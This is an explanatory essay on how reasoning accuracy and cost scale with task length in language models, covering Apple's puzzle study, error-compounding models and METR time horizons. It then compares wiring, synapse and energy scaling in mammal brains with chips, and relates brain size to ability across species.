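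On small puzzles, models without reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium ones. Beyond some size, which varied by model and puzzle, both kinds failed almost every time. The reasoning models' token use rose with puzzle size until shortly before that point and then fell, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face a fundamental limit on how far their reasoning can scale.

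Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected to the design of Apple's tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat that Apple used, so the models were marked wrong on cases that cannot be solved. The prompt for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, although a nearly shortest one takes only linear time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move, at about ten tokens each. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The full list has 32,767 moves and would take over 300,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the point is sound, because the list of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks, while the length of the program hardly changes.

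The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen himself estimated that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but most models failed before nine. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with up to eight disks and found no truncated output. The Decoder reported on a Spanish study that split the puzzle into stages so that models didn't have to write the whole solution at once. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro still managed only seven disks. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, sided with Apple but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

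A sudden failure doesn't need a special explanation, however, because errors compound over the moves. With accuracy p per move and no recovery, a model solves the puzzle with probability p^(2^n − 1):

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
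| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

At 99% accuracy per move, most of the fall in the success rate happens between five and eight disks, even though no single move gets harder. In a larger study from April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops, often of more than 50%, past a certain size. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. But a program that followed the right algorithm with a small chance of error at each move would show the same sharp drop.

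Compounding errors don't explain all of Apple's results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed within 50 with twelve. It also went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing, where the three-pair puzzle needs only 11. The researchers suspect that River Crossing was rarer in the training data.

### Errors over many steps

A fixed chance of error per step is itself only an approximation. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested it on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and doing long arithmetic, with three models and 200,000 prompts. It fitted poorly. They propose that small errors in attention build up over the text and cause a wrong answer once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, r for the noise per token and q for the number of directions in which the output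 can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. If accuracy is 63% at a length of 100, the formula gives 98% at 50 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gives 63% at 100 would give 80% and 40%. Accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, but for very long tasks it falls only as 1/c², much more slowly than an exponential. The formula fitted most of the tasks well, although it failed completely on one.

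How errors affect cost depends on when someone notices them. Suppose a task has n steps, each costing one unit, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others.

| How the model deals with errors | Cost grows as | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only the final result, and start again if it is wrong | n/p^n | 273 | 23 million |
| Check every step, and repeat only the wrong ones | n/p | 101 | 1,010 |
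| No checking, but vote on every step | about n·log n | about 200 | about 3,000 |

The computation needed for the first method grows exponentially with the number of steps, and for the second it grows linearly. In the third, the model answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by two or three votes. Each additional vote in the lead makes a wrong result about a hundred times less likely, so the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

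In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested how well voting works when a model is given the solution strategy and makes each move in a separate call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move, so voting works well. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost error-free, but the model was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting can't fix those moves because the wrong answer wins the vote. The difficult moves varied from model to model, so they don't seem to be inherently hard.

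In LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, the model predicts eight moves ahead when its repeated answers disagree, starting from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD then chooses the next move by a vote among these longer predictions. Looking ahead exposes some mistakes that aren't obvious from a single move. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves) in 76% of runs, whereas predicting each move in isolation had failed beyond 11 of each colour. GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 of each colour (323 moves) in 80% of runs. These models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

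Recovering from mistakes matters at least as much as accuracy per step, and Sinha and colleagues' adding task suggests that training for reasoning improves recovery. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared about 30 failed attempts by GPT-4 with a similar number by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed.

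### Task length in human time

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord suggested a simple explanation for how success declines with length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length t is

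S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. It then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Success falls to 25% at twice the horizon and 12.5% at three times. For a success rate of 80%, the task has to be about a third as long as h.

METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so models were less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. Both horizons grew at about the same pace. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the constant rate after a falling rate fitted better in a new analysis. On this view, the longer a model has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

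Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates by task length can't establish that a model becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose some tasks are hard for a model and others easy, and each has its own constant failure rate. At moderate lengths the model already fails most of the hard tasks, so a further increase in length mainly affects the easy ones. The overall success rate then falls more and more slowly, even though the failure rate within each task stays constant.

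If the failure rate is constant during each task, the chance of succeeding four times in a row at length t equals the chance of succeeding once at length 4t. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one, but in METR's data it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, according to an analysis that Zhao cites. Repeated runs of a task thus agree with each other more often than a constant rate would produce. Either the failure rate rises during a task, or the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how difficult models find it. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell which explanation is right.

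None of these studies measures how cost in money grows with task length, so any formula for it depends on assumptions. If each attempt costs an amount proportional to the task's length t, failures are random, and someone can recognise a success, the expected cost grows as t·2^(t/h), where h is the model's horizon. A task ten times as long as the horizon would take 1,024 attempts on average, or 32 if the horizon doubled. The cost therefore grows exponentially with task length for a given model, but a modest improvement in the model greatly reduces it.

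The agreement between repeated runs suggests that luck matters less than the formula assumes. If so, a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, and paying for more attempts helps less than predicted. The developer would do better to add checks during the task or use a stronger model.

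## How wiring and energy use grow in brains and in chips

Extra neurons take up space in an animal's skull and use energy from its food, and biologists have measured both. Much of this work concerns the cerebral cortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain. Its grey matter contains the neurons' cell bodies, their dendrites (the branches that receive inputs) and most of their synapses. The white matter underneath consists mainly of axons, the long fibres that carry signals from one area to another.

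### The size of the cortex

To count the neurons in a brain, researchers can dissolve the tissue into a liquid full of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count a sample under a microscope. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, used counts of this kind to compare five rodents, from the mouse to the capybara, with nine primates and a tree shrew. Humans were not in the sample. For each group they fitted volume as a power of the number of cortical neurons, M:

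| Volume | Exponent in rodents | Exponent in primates | Increase for 10 times the neurons, rodents | Increase for 10 times the neurons, primates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex | 1.65 | 0.97 | 45 times | 9 times |
| Grey matter | 1.59 | 0.92 | 39 times | 8 times |
| White matter | 2.01 | 1.08 | 102 times | 12 times |

Each half of a capybara's cortex has 153 million neurons in about 22 cubic centimetres. In a marmoset, a small monkey, each half has 120 million neurons in less than 3 cubic centimetres.

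As brains get larger, white matter grows faster than grey matter in both rodents and primates. The volume of white matter is 8% of that of grey matter in a mouse and 30% in a capybara. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, found the same trend in brain scans, with white matter volume growing as the 1.16 power of grey matter volume. Because this rule relates one volume to another, it looks much the same in all mammals and does not show how differently rodents and primates add neurons.

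Primates seem to be the exception. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the number of neurons per gram of cortex falls as the 0.69 power of the number of neurons across rodents, rabbits, hoofed animals and several other groups, but only as the 0.15 power in primates. The mass of the cortex therefore grows as the 1.69 power of the number of neurons in the other mammals and as the 1.15 power in primates. The primate exponent is uncertain, but estimates of it are far below the exponent for other mammals. The lower exponent explains how the human cortex can have 12 to 16 billion neurons when those of whales and elephants have 6 to 11 billion, the figures given in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

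### Why wiring takes up so much space

A geometric argument shows why a brain's volume might grow faster than its number of neurons. In *Brain Size and Number of Neurons*, Braitenberg (2001) imagines a brain as a cube filled with fibres of equal thickness. Its volume is the number of neurons times the fibre length per neuron times the cross-section of a fibre, which is set to one square micrometre. If the fibre length per neuron is the same regardless of brain size, volume grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

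Now suppose that each neuron must reach across the brain, so that its fibre is as long as the side of the cube, V^(1/3). Then

V = M·V^(1/3), which gives V^(2/3) = M, and so V = M^(3/2).

A brain with ten times as many neurons needs 32 times the volume, because extra neurons make the brain wider, a wider brain needs longer fibres, and the longer fibres make it wider still.

Connecting each of M neurons to every other would be impractical. It would take about M² fibres with an average length of half the brain's side, giving a volume of about 0.35·M³, or 350 cubic kilometres for ten billion neurons. A more compact arrangement divides the brain into √M compartments of √M neurons each, and each neuron in a compartment sends one fibre to a different compartment. This links every pair of compartments directly with only M long fibres, and the volume is again a multiple of M^(3/2).

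Braitenberg compared these rules with real brains. In the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, the most numerous neurons have fibres a few millimetres long whatever the size of the animal, so its volume grows roughly linearly with its number of neurons. For whole brains, four of the five species examined fitted the 3/2 rule, while humans had more neurons than it predicts. More recent counts show a larger discrepancy for humans. For a rat, with 200 million neurons, the rule predicts a brain of 2.8 cubic centimetres, not far from the actual 1.8 grams. For a human, with 86 billion neurons, it predicts 25 litres. Most of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where the rule shouldn't apply, but even the 16 billion in the cortex would need 2 litres, more than the volume of the whole brain.

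The data from Ventura-Antunes and colleagues show which part of the argument fails in primates. The volume of white matter is the number of axons in it times their average length times their average cross-section, so the exponents of the three add up:

| Growth with the number of cortical neurons | Exponent in rodents | Exponent in primates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of axons in white matter | 0.99 | 0.84 |
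| Average length of an axon | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Average cross-section of an axon | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Volume of white matter | 2.01 | 1.08 |

Ventura-Antunes and colleagues inferred these values from the volume and surface of the white matter and the number of supporting cells in it, rather than measuring individual axons, so the columns add up by construction. The rodent axons lengthen in step with the width of the white matter, as the cube argument requires, and they also get thicker, which speeds up their signals. In primates, a smaller share of the neurons send an axon through the white matter as the cortex grows, although this estimate has a wide margin of error. Primate axons also lengthen more slowly than the brain widens, because a more folded cortex brings distant areas closer together. The estimated average time for a signal to cross the white matter therefore grows only as M^0.19 in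 primates, compared with M^0.54 in rodents.

### Synapses per neuron

A cubic centimetre of cortex contains roughly 500 billion synapses. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, collected figures for eight mammals and found no trend in this density with the size of the cortex. If the density is constant, the number of synapses grows in proportion to the volume of grey matter, which grows as M^1.59 in rodents and M^0.92 in primates, where M is the number of neurons. A tenfold increase in neurons would then give each neuron about four times as many synapses in a rodent brain, but no more in a primate brain.

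Artificial networks show the same two patterns. When the width and depth of a transformer grow together, the number of parameters grows as the 1.5 power of the number of units, which is close to the exponent relating synapses to neurons in rodents. When only depth grows, the number of parameters is proportional to the number of units. In primates, the number of synapses is likewise nearly proportional to the number of neurons.

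*Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* concluded that synapses per neuron grow as the square root of the number of neurons, M, in all mammals. This follows from a constant density of synapses and an older finding that the density of neurons falls inversely with the cube root of brain volume. Primates don't follow that rule for neuron density, so the square root probably doesn't hold for them either.

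The measurements are too scattered to establish a trend in synapses per neuron across mammals. Reported densities range from 270 billion synapses per cubic centimetre in the cat to 1,100 billion in the dolphin, and the mouse has 3.5 times the density of the rat. Multiplying each species' density by its volume of grey matter per neuron gives about 16,000 synapses per neuron in the mouse, 8,000 in the rat, 6,000 in one macaque species and 12,500 in another. The difference between two rodents, or between two macaques, can be as large as any trend across mammals.

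An average for a species also leaves out large differences within one brain. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reviews counts of spines, the small bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. Neurons in the mouse cortex have more spines than those in the macaque's main visual area, but fewer than those in part of its prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and working memory.

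### Energy per neuron

The brain runs on glucose, and researchers can measure how much it uses by giving an animal a labelled substance that cells take up in the same way. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) combined published measurements of glucose use in awake animals with neuron counts for the same species. Both were available for only six mammals. The last column is in femtomoles, each of which is about 600 million molecules.

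| Species | Neurons in the brain | Brain mass (grams) | Glucose per gram (micromoles per minute) | Glucose per neuron (femtomoles per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 0.4 | 0.89 | 5.20 |
| Rat | 200 million | 1.8 | 0.68 | 6.10 |
| Squirrel | 472 million | 5.5 | 0.60 | 7.05 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 87 | 0.36 | 4.93 |
| Baboon | 10.9 billion | 149 | 0.44 | 6.00 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,509 | 0.31 | 5.44 |

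From mouse to human, the number of neurons rises 1,213-fold, while glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% and doesn't follow brain size. Energy use therefore grows almost linearly with the number of neurons, with a fitted exponent of 0.99. At the average rate per neuron, a brain with 86 billion neurons needs 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. An ancestor with a brain the size of an orangutan's would have needed another 180 kilocalories a day to support twice as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel suggests that our ancestors could meet this need only because cooking gave them more energy from their food.

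Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that the brain's energy use grows as the 0.86 power of its volume. This less-than-linear growth is consistent with constant energy use per neuron, because larger brains have fewer neurons per gram. In the six species, the number of neurons grows as about the 0.88 power of brain mass. If each neuron uses the same energy, total energy use must also grow as the 0.88 power of mass, which is within the error of Karbowski's exponent. Herculano-Houzel took the glucose measurements from Karbowski's collection, so the two results don't rest on separate energy data.

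Karbowski and Herculano-Houzel differ, however, on the energy use of a single neuron. Karbowski used older estimates of neuron density and concluded that energy use per cortical neuron rises with volume, with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.17. Over the size range from mouse to human, energy use per neuron would increase by a factor of 1.5 to 4. Herculano-Houzel objects that neuron density follows no common rule across mammals, so the exponent depends on which species are in the sample.

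That objection also applies to a sample of three rodents and three primates. Among the rodents, energy use per neuron rises steadily with brain size, with an exponent of 1.16 between mouse and squirrel. Among the primates, it shows no clear trend. The overall exponent is near 1 partly because primates as a group use slightly less energy per neuron than the larger rodents. Oxygen use, measured in only four of the species, varies by a factor of 1.8 and is highest in the macaque, although the macaque's glucose use per neuron is the lowest of all. The measurement errors therefore appear to be about as large as the differences between species.

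The constant is also an average over neurons that use very different amounts of energy. A neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, which has about 80% of the brain's neurons. The average stays stable only because the ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons is stable too.

Even so, six species are enough to rule out steep growth. If energy grew as M^1.5, a human neuron would use 35 times as much energy as a mouse neuron. If it grew as M², a human neuron would use 1,200 times as much. But an exponent of 0.95 or 1.05 would be hard to distinguish from 1.

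Each synapse gets less energy in larger brains. A gram of human brain uses about a third as much glucose as a gram of mouse brain, so if both contain the same number of synapses, each human synapse gets about a third of the energy. Karbowski suggests that neurons in larger brains fire less often, or that their signals more often fail to release any chemical messenger at the synapse.

### Boahen's comparison

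Kwabena Boahen, a Stanford bioengineer who designs chips modelled on the brain, argues that computers lack this linear growth. In the abstract of a lecture, TU Dresden's *Scaling Knowledge Processing from 2D Chips to 3D Brains* (2024), he states that a computer's energy use grows with the square of the number of its processors, while a brain's grows linearly with its number of neurons. He says this is why a human brain uses 25 watts rather than 2 terawatts, about the output of 2,000 large power stations. A 2025 version of the claim gives 3 terawatts. The idea goes back at least to a talk announced by Virginia Tech (2021).

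Sending a unit's output now takes 1,000 times as much energy as computing it, according to Boahen's *3D Silicon Brains*. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, explains that longer wires use more energy, and that stacking transistors in three dimensions would shorten the wires but make the chip harder to cool.

The supplement to Boahen (2022), in *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence*, a paper in Nature, contains the derivation. It assumes that wires fill most of the space, that sending signals along them uses most of the energy, and that a signal uses energy in proportion to the distance it travels. Each of the M units has a long wire of its own that spans the chip, and n short wires, each one unit of length, that make its connections. With lengths measured in widths of a wire, a total length W fills a square with side W^(1/2) or a cube with side W^(1/3).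 In d dimensions the side is W^(1/d), and so

W = M·(W^(1/d) + n).

A network of 256 units with 80 connections each fits in a square with a side of 320 or a cube with a side of 30.5. The square contains 3.6 times as much wire as the cube, so a pass through the network takes 3.6 times as much energy.

To see what happens in larger networks, Boahen lets n grow in proportion to the length of the long wire, which keeps the amount of wire per connection constant. Both terms in the brackets are then proportional to W^(1/d), which leaves

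W ∝ M·W^(1/d), and so W ∝ M^(d/(d−1)).

In a flat chip, total wire length, and therefore energy use, grows as M². In three dimensions, both grow as M^(3/2), by the same algebra as for Braitenberg's cube.

The exponent falls from 3/2 to 1 because of the need to shed heat. If every unit signals in every pass, the heat grows as M^(3/2), but the surface of the cube, through which the heat escapes, grows only as W^(2/3), which is M, so a large enough cube would overheat. To prevent this, the share of units that signal must fall as 1/√M, which makes energy grow as M^(3/2)/M^(1/2) = M. A three-dimensional device must therefore keep its energy growth linear, which wiring alone doesn't achieve. A flat chip's area grows as M², as fast as its heat, so all its units can keep signalling and its energy use stays quadratic. According to Stanford Medicine's *Mind in the machine*, Boahen applies the same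 reasoning to brains, which would overheat if most of their neurons signalled constantly.

If few units can signal, each signal has to convey more. When exactly one of the 1,024 units in a layer signals, its identity alone carries 10 bits of information, because there are 2¹⁰ possibilities. The receiver must then tell which unit signalled and when, and Boahen proposes doing this by imitating dendrites. In his simulation, pulses that arrive 7 milliseconds apart at successive neighbouring points push a lasting voltage along the dendrite. Such a detector would respond only to signals in the right order. Mixture-of-experts models already reduce the active share of a network as it grows, but they do so by choosing blocks of parameters, not by changing how units signal.

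### Neurons or connections

Boahen measures a network's size in units, and in his model the number of connections grows faster than the number of units. In the flat chip, n is proportional to M, so a network with ten times as many units has a hundred times as many connections and uses a hundred times the energy. The energy per connection stays the same, so energy use grows quadratically with the number of units but linearly with the number of connections.

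The flat chip does have a real disadvantage in a second version, where Boahen lets n grow only as √M. A flat network then has as many connections as a three-dimensional one, but its long wires alone still make the energy grow as M², so the energy per connection rises as √M. The table compares these cases with the six mammals, assuming that their number of synapses is proportional to brain mass.

| Case | Connections grow as | Energy grows as | Energy per connection grows as |
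|---|---|---|---|
| Flat chip, n ∝ M | M² | M² | constant |
| Flat chip, n ∝ √M | M^1.5 | M² | M^0.5 |
| Three dimensions, all units signal | M^1.5 | M^1.5 | constant |
| Three dimensions, signals limited by heat | M^1.5 | M | M^−0.5 |
| Six mammals | about M^1.15 | about M | about M^−0.15 |

Brains match the heat-limited model in total energy use but not in energy per synapse. In the model, energy per synapse falls 35-fold from mouse to human. The measured fall is about threefold if synapses are equally dense in both species, and there is none if Karbowski's separate densities for mouse and human cortex are right. In primates, the cortex grows nearly in proportion to its number of neurons, so the wire per neuron hardly increases. Total energy can therefore grow linearly without the steep drop in signalling that Boahen's account requires.

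Brain-like chips generally use packet switching, in which many units share wires and each signal carries an address, rather than giving each unit its own long wire. Boahen calculates that the energy for M units then grows as M^1.75 times the logarithm of M, and that packet switching uses less energy than separate wires in a flat chip beyond about 200,000 units. So for standard practice as he describes it, the exponent is nearer 1.75 than 2.

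### Where the terawatts come from

The 2-terawatt figure appears to come from multiplying 25 watts by 86 billion neurons, which gives 2.15 terawatts. The 3-terawatt figure may come from rounder inputs, since 30 watts times 100 billion neurons is exactly 3 terawatts.

Multiplying by the number of neurons assumes that the linear and quadratic curves meet at a size of one neuron, which the derivation does not justify. If they met at the size of a mouse brain, with 71 million neurons, a quadratic system with 86 billion neurons would need about 30 kilowatts. An exponent determines how fast energy use grows but not how much energy a system of a given size uses, so the claim also needs a constant from another source.

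For chips, Boahen's supplement assumes wires 0.1 micrometres apart and 100 femtojoules for each millimetre a signal travels. A flat chip with M units needs a total length of wire about M²/2 times that spacing, so with 86 billion units, a pass in which every unit signals would use 37 kilojoules. Ten passes a second would use 370 kilowatts, and reaching 2 terawatts would take about 54 million passes a second. The 2-terawatt figure illustrates the effect of squaring 86 billion and shouldn't be read as an estimate of what a brain-sized computer would use.

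### Accelerators as engineers build them

The AI accelerators that run language models, such as the H100, keep the weights in memory and run them through the same arithmetic circuits in turn. They don't have a circuit or a wire for each unit of the network, as the chip in the derivation does. A larger model has more weights to read and needs more operations, but each weight travels about the same distance. The energy per operation therefore shouldn't rise with the size of the network, as long as the model fits on the chip.

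Boahen makes the same assumption elsewhere in the supplement, when he estimates how GPT-3 would run on a Pixel 4 phone. He takes the measured time for a model with 109 million parameters and scales it up in proportion to parameters and tokens. A passage of 4,096 tokens would take nearly five hours. To keep up with conversation, the phone would have to work 15 times faster, and its battery would then last about four minutes.

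Distance starts to matter when a model no longer fits on one chip or in one server. In Erdil's cost model, Llama 3.1 405B became disproportionately expensive once it no longer fitted in a single server. That result is about cost rather than energy, and it comes from comparing only two models. It suggests that communication raises costs in jumps at certain sizes, rather than steadily with every unit added.

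If energy use is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, as the FLOP count per token is, it grows as M^1.5 to M² as transformers get wider. This is close to Boahen's exponent when size is measured in units. Brains differ mostly because each new unit adds far fewer connections in a primate brain than in a transformer.

### Energy per operation

The exponents don't show whether brains or chips use less energy to begin with. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the two by counting each signal that arrives at a synapse as one operation. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and its neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on average, so it performs 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 20 watts, that is 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule.

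Most of the 170 AI accelerators in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp uses do fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule. Some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed that efficiency. If current trends continue, a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation within a decade.

Using one weight takes a multiplication and an addition, which chip makers usually count as two operations. An H100 does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a rated power of 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, so it can use about 0.7 trillion weights per joule. By this count the brain is 5 to 50 times as efficient as an H100 at full speed. This lead is substantial but far smaller than the factor of 80 billion between 25 watts and 2 terawatts.

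The estimate for the brain could be off in either direction. Many signals that reach a synapse release no chemical messenger, so fewer operations are completed than signals arrive. On the other hand, some of the 20 watts goes to keeping the cells alive, and a synapse may do more than a single multiplication. Olin-Ammentorp calls it reductive to equate a synapse's operation with a multiplication.

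Some language models use less energy per word than a human brain. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on H100 or newer B200 chips used less than that. The figure for people includes the energy the brain uses for everything besides talking, because a speaker can't switch the rest off.

The models reach this efficiency only in batches, which share the energy for loading the weights among many requests. A brain is efficient without batching because it keeps its synapses where it uses them and has no weights to load. If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, an estimate based on how much synapses vary in size, a human brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes this way. The largest accelerator in the survey has 288 gigabytes of memory, and it has to move data from that memory to its arithmetic circuits before computing with it.

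## What a larger brain gains in ability

Researchers can plot a language model's loss against its number of parameters. Brains have no comparable score, so biologists and psychologists use substitutes. They have compared brain mass with body mass across species, brain size or neuron number with animals' performance on simple tasks, and brain volume with test scores in people. People have cited the graph of brain mass against body mass in the debate about AI, although it doesn't measure ability.

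### Brain mass and body mass

Larger mammals have larger brains, but brains grow more slowly than bodies. Biologists call a relation of this kind allometry and usually write it as a power law:

brain mass = a·(body mass)^b.

For mammals, most estimates of b, the slope of the line on logarithmic axes, lie between 2/3 and 3/4. A slope of 2/3 would fit a brain that grows in proportion to the body's surface area, and 3/4 would fit one limited by the energy it needs. With b = 2/3, a mammal with ten times the body mass has 4.6 times the brain mass.

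Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed such a graph at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. He had just argued that pre-training, the training of ever larger models on ever more text, would end because "we have but one internet". On his graph, the line for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) was steeper than the line for other mammals. According to the partial transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he called this a precedent, an example of "biology figuring out some kind of different scaling". *An observation on self-play*, a post about the talk, interprets this to mean that machine learning has so far found only the first of several scaling laws. It also cites a 2017 talk in which Sutskever suggested that hominins became intelligent quickly because their main rivals were other hominins. He compared this to self-play, in which AI systems train by competing with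 each other.

The steeper line also appears in the most detailed data. In *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) fitted brain mass against body mass for 1,311 living and 107 extinct species and found 30 groups whose lines differ in slope or height.

| Group | Slope | 95% confidence interval | Brain mass multiplies by, for ten times the body mass |
|---|---|---|---|
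| Ancestral mammals | 0.51 | 0.47–0.55 | 3.2 |
| Great apes | 0.23 | 0.09–0.37 | 1.7 |
| Hominins | 1.10 | 0.74–1.46 | 12.5 |

The hominin slope is uncertain because it is based on 11 species, but even the low end of its interval is well above the slope for great apes. The variance in brain size is 6.45 times as large among hominins as among great apes, while the variance in body size is only 1.58 times as large. The hominin slope is steep because brains grew a great deal while bodies stayed within a fairly narrow range of sizes.

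The graph plots brain mass against body mass, so its exponent describes how brain mass grows with body mass. A steeper line doesn't show that each gram of brain does more. A scaling law for networks relates size to loss, so its exponent does describe how performance changes with size. The closest AI equivalent of the brain-body graph would plot companies' computing budgets against their total spending. A steep line there would show that some companies put a growing share of their money into computing as they spend more, but not whether their models make better use of it.

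Brain mass relative to body mass can mislead, even as a rough guide to ability. Smaers and colleagues compare the polar bear with the California sea lion, which has a similar body mass. The bear's brain is twice as large, but the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions associated with higher cognition, relative to regions for basic bodily and sensory functions. Seals and sea lions have small brains for their size mainly because their bodies became large, so this need not mean that they lost any ability.

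The line may not be straight either. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, added a squared term to the usual formula:

log(brain) = a + b·log(body) + c·(log(body))².

They found that c is slightly negative across 1,504 mammal species, so the line bends downwards. Brain mass rises about 44% less steeply with body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. This single curve fitted the data better than a separate straight line for each order. Some of the differences in slope that biologists had tried to explain may therefore come from fitting straight lines to different parts of one curve.

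The curve can't explain the hominin slope, because it predicts shallower slopes for larger animals, and hominins are fairly large. Venditti and colleagues also found that relative brain size changed 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than the background rate for mammals. They describe this as the fast end of a trend that had run through primates for over 55 million years. Brain mass increased on more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, and body mass on fewer than 65%. Sutskever's graph is therefore good evidence that larger brains began to evolve for a given body size. Researchers have to test animals to find out what abilities the extra brain mass provided.

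### Ability and brain size across species

The ManyPrimates research collaboration gave the same memory test to 421 primates from 41 species. An experimenter hid a reward under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup immediately or after 15 or 30 seconds. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores with brain size. The share of correct choices rose by 8 percentage points for each doubling of brain mass, or 26 for each tenfold increase.

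The relation was much tighter among the 11 species with at least ten animals tested, probably because averaging removed much of the variation between individuals. For these species, the fitted line predicts 40% correct choices for a brain of 10 grams, compared with 33% from guessing. It predicts 66% for 100 grams and 83% for 420 grams, about the size of a chimpanzee's brain.

Scores on the test rise slowly with brain size, but they don't give a scaling law that can be compared with the one for a neural network's loss. The fit is a straight line against the logarithm of brain mass, so the error has no single exponent. The predicted error falls from 60% to 34% over the first tenfold increase in brain mass, which corresponds to a power of about 0.25, but between 100 and 420 grams the power is 0.46. The fit would also predict scores above 100% for brains heavier than about 2 kilograms.

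van Schaik and colleagues also tried the encephalization quotient, a common measure of relative brain size. It divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body, 0.12·P^0.667 grams, where P is body mass in grams. For a person of 65 kilograms, the expected brain mass is about 195 grams, so a brain of 1,350 grams has a quotient of about 7. The quotient had no detectable effect on the memory scores, and particular brain regions predicted them no better than the whole brain did. Larger-brained species also did better when there was no delay, and their scores fell with time at the same rate as those of other species. The test therefore seems to measure attention at least as much as memory.

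Relative brain size sometimes predicts ability better than absolute size does. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a review, cites a comparison of 567 animals from 36 species in which primates with larger brains showed more self-control. It also cites a study of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem. In birds, relative size is the better predictor of innovation, the invention of new ways to find food, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*. Ostriches, emus and turkeys have large brains for birds, but they rarely innovate. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a later survey, which found that bird innovation also rises with absolute brain size and with the number of neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain.

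Birds help test whether brain mass or neuron number matters more for ability. In primates, brain mass and estimated neuron number are so closely correlated (above 0.98) that studies can hardly separate their effects. But *Bird brains* explains that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. Their neurons are small and close together, which may also make signalling faster. This would explain how a crow can solve problems that animals with much larger brains cannot.

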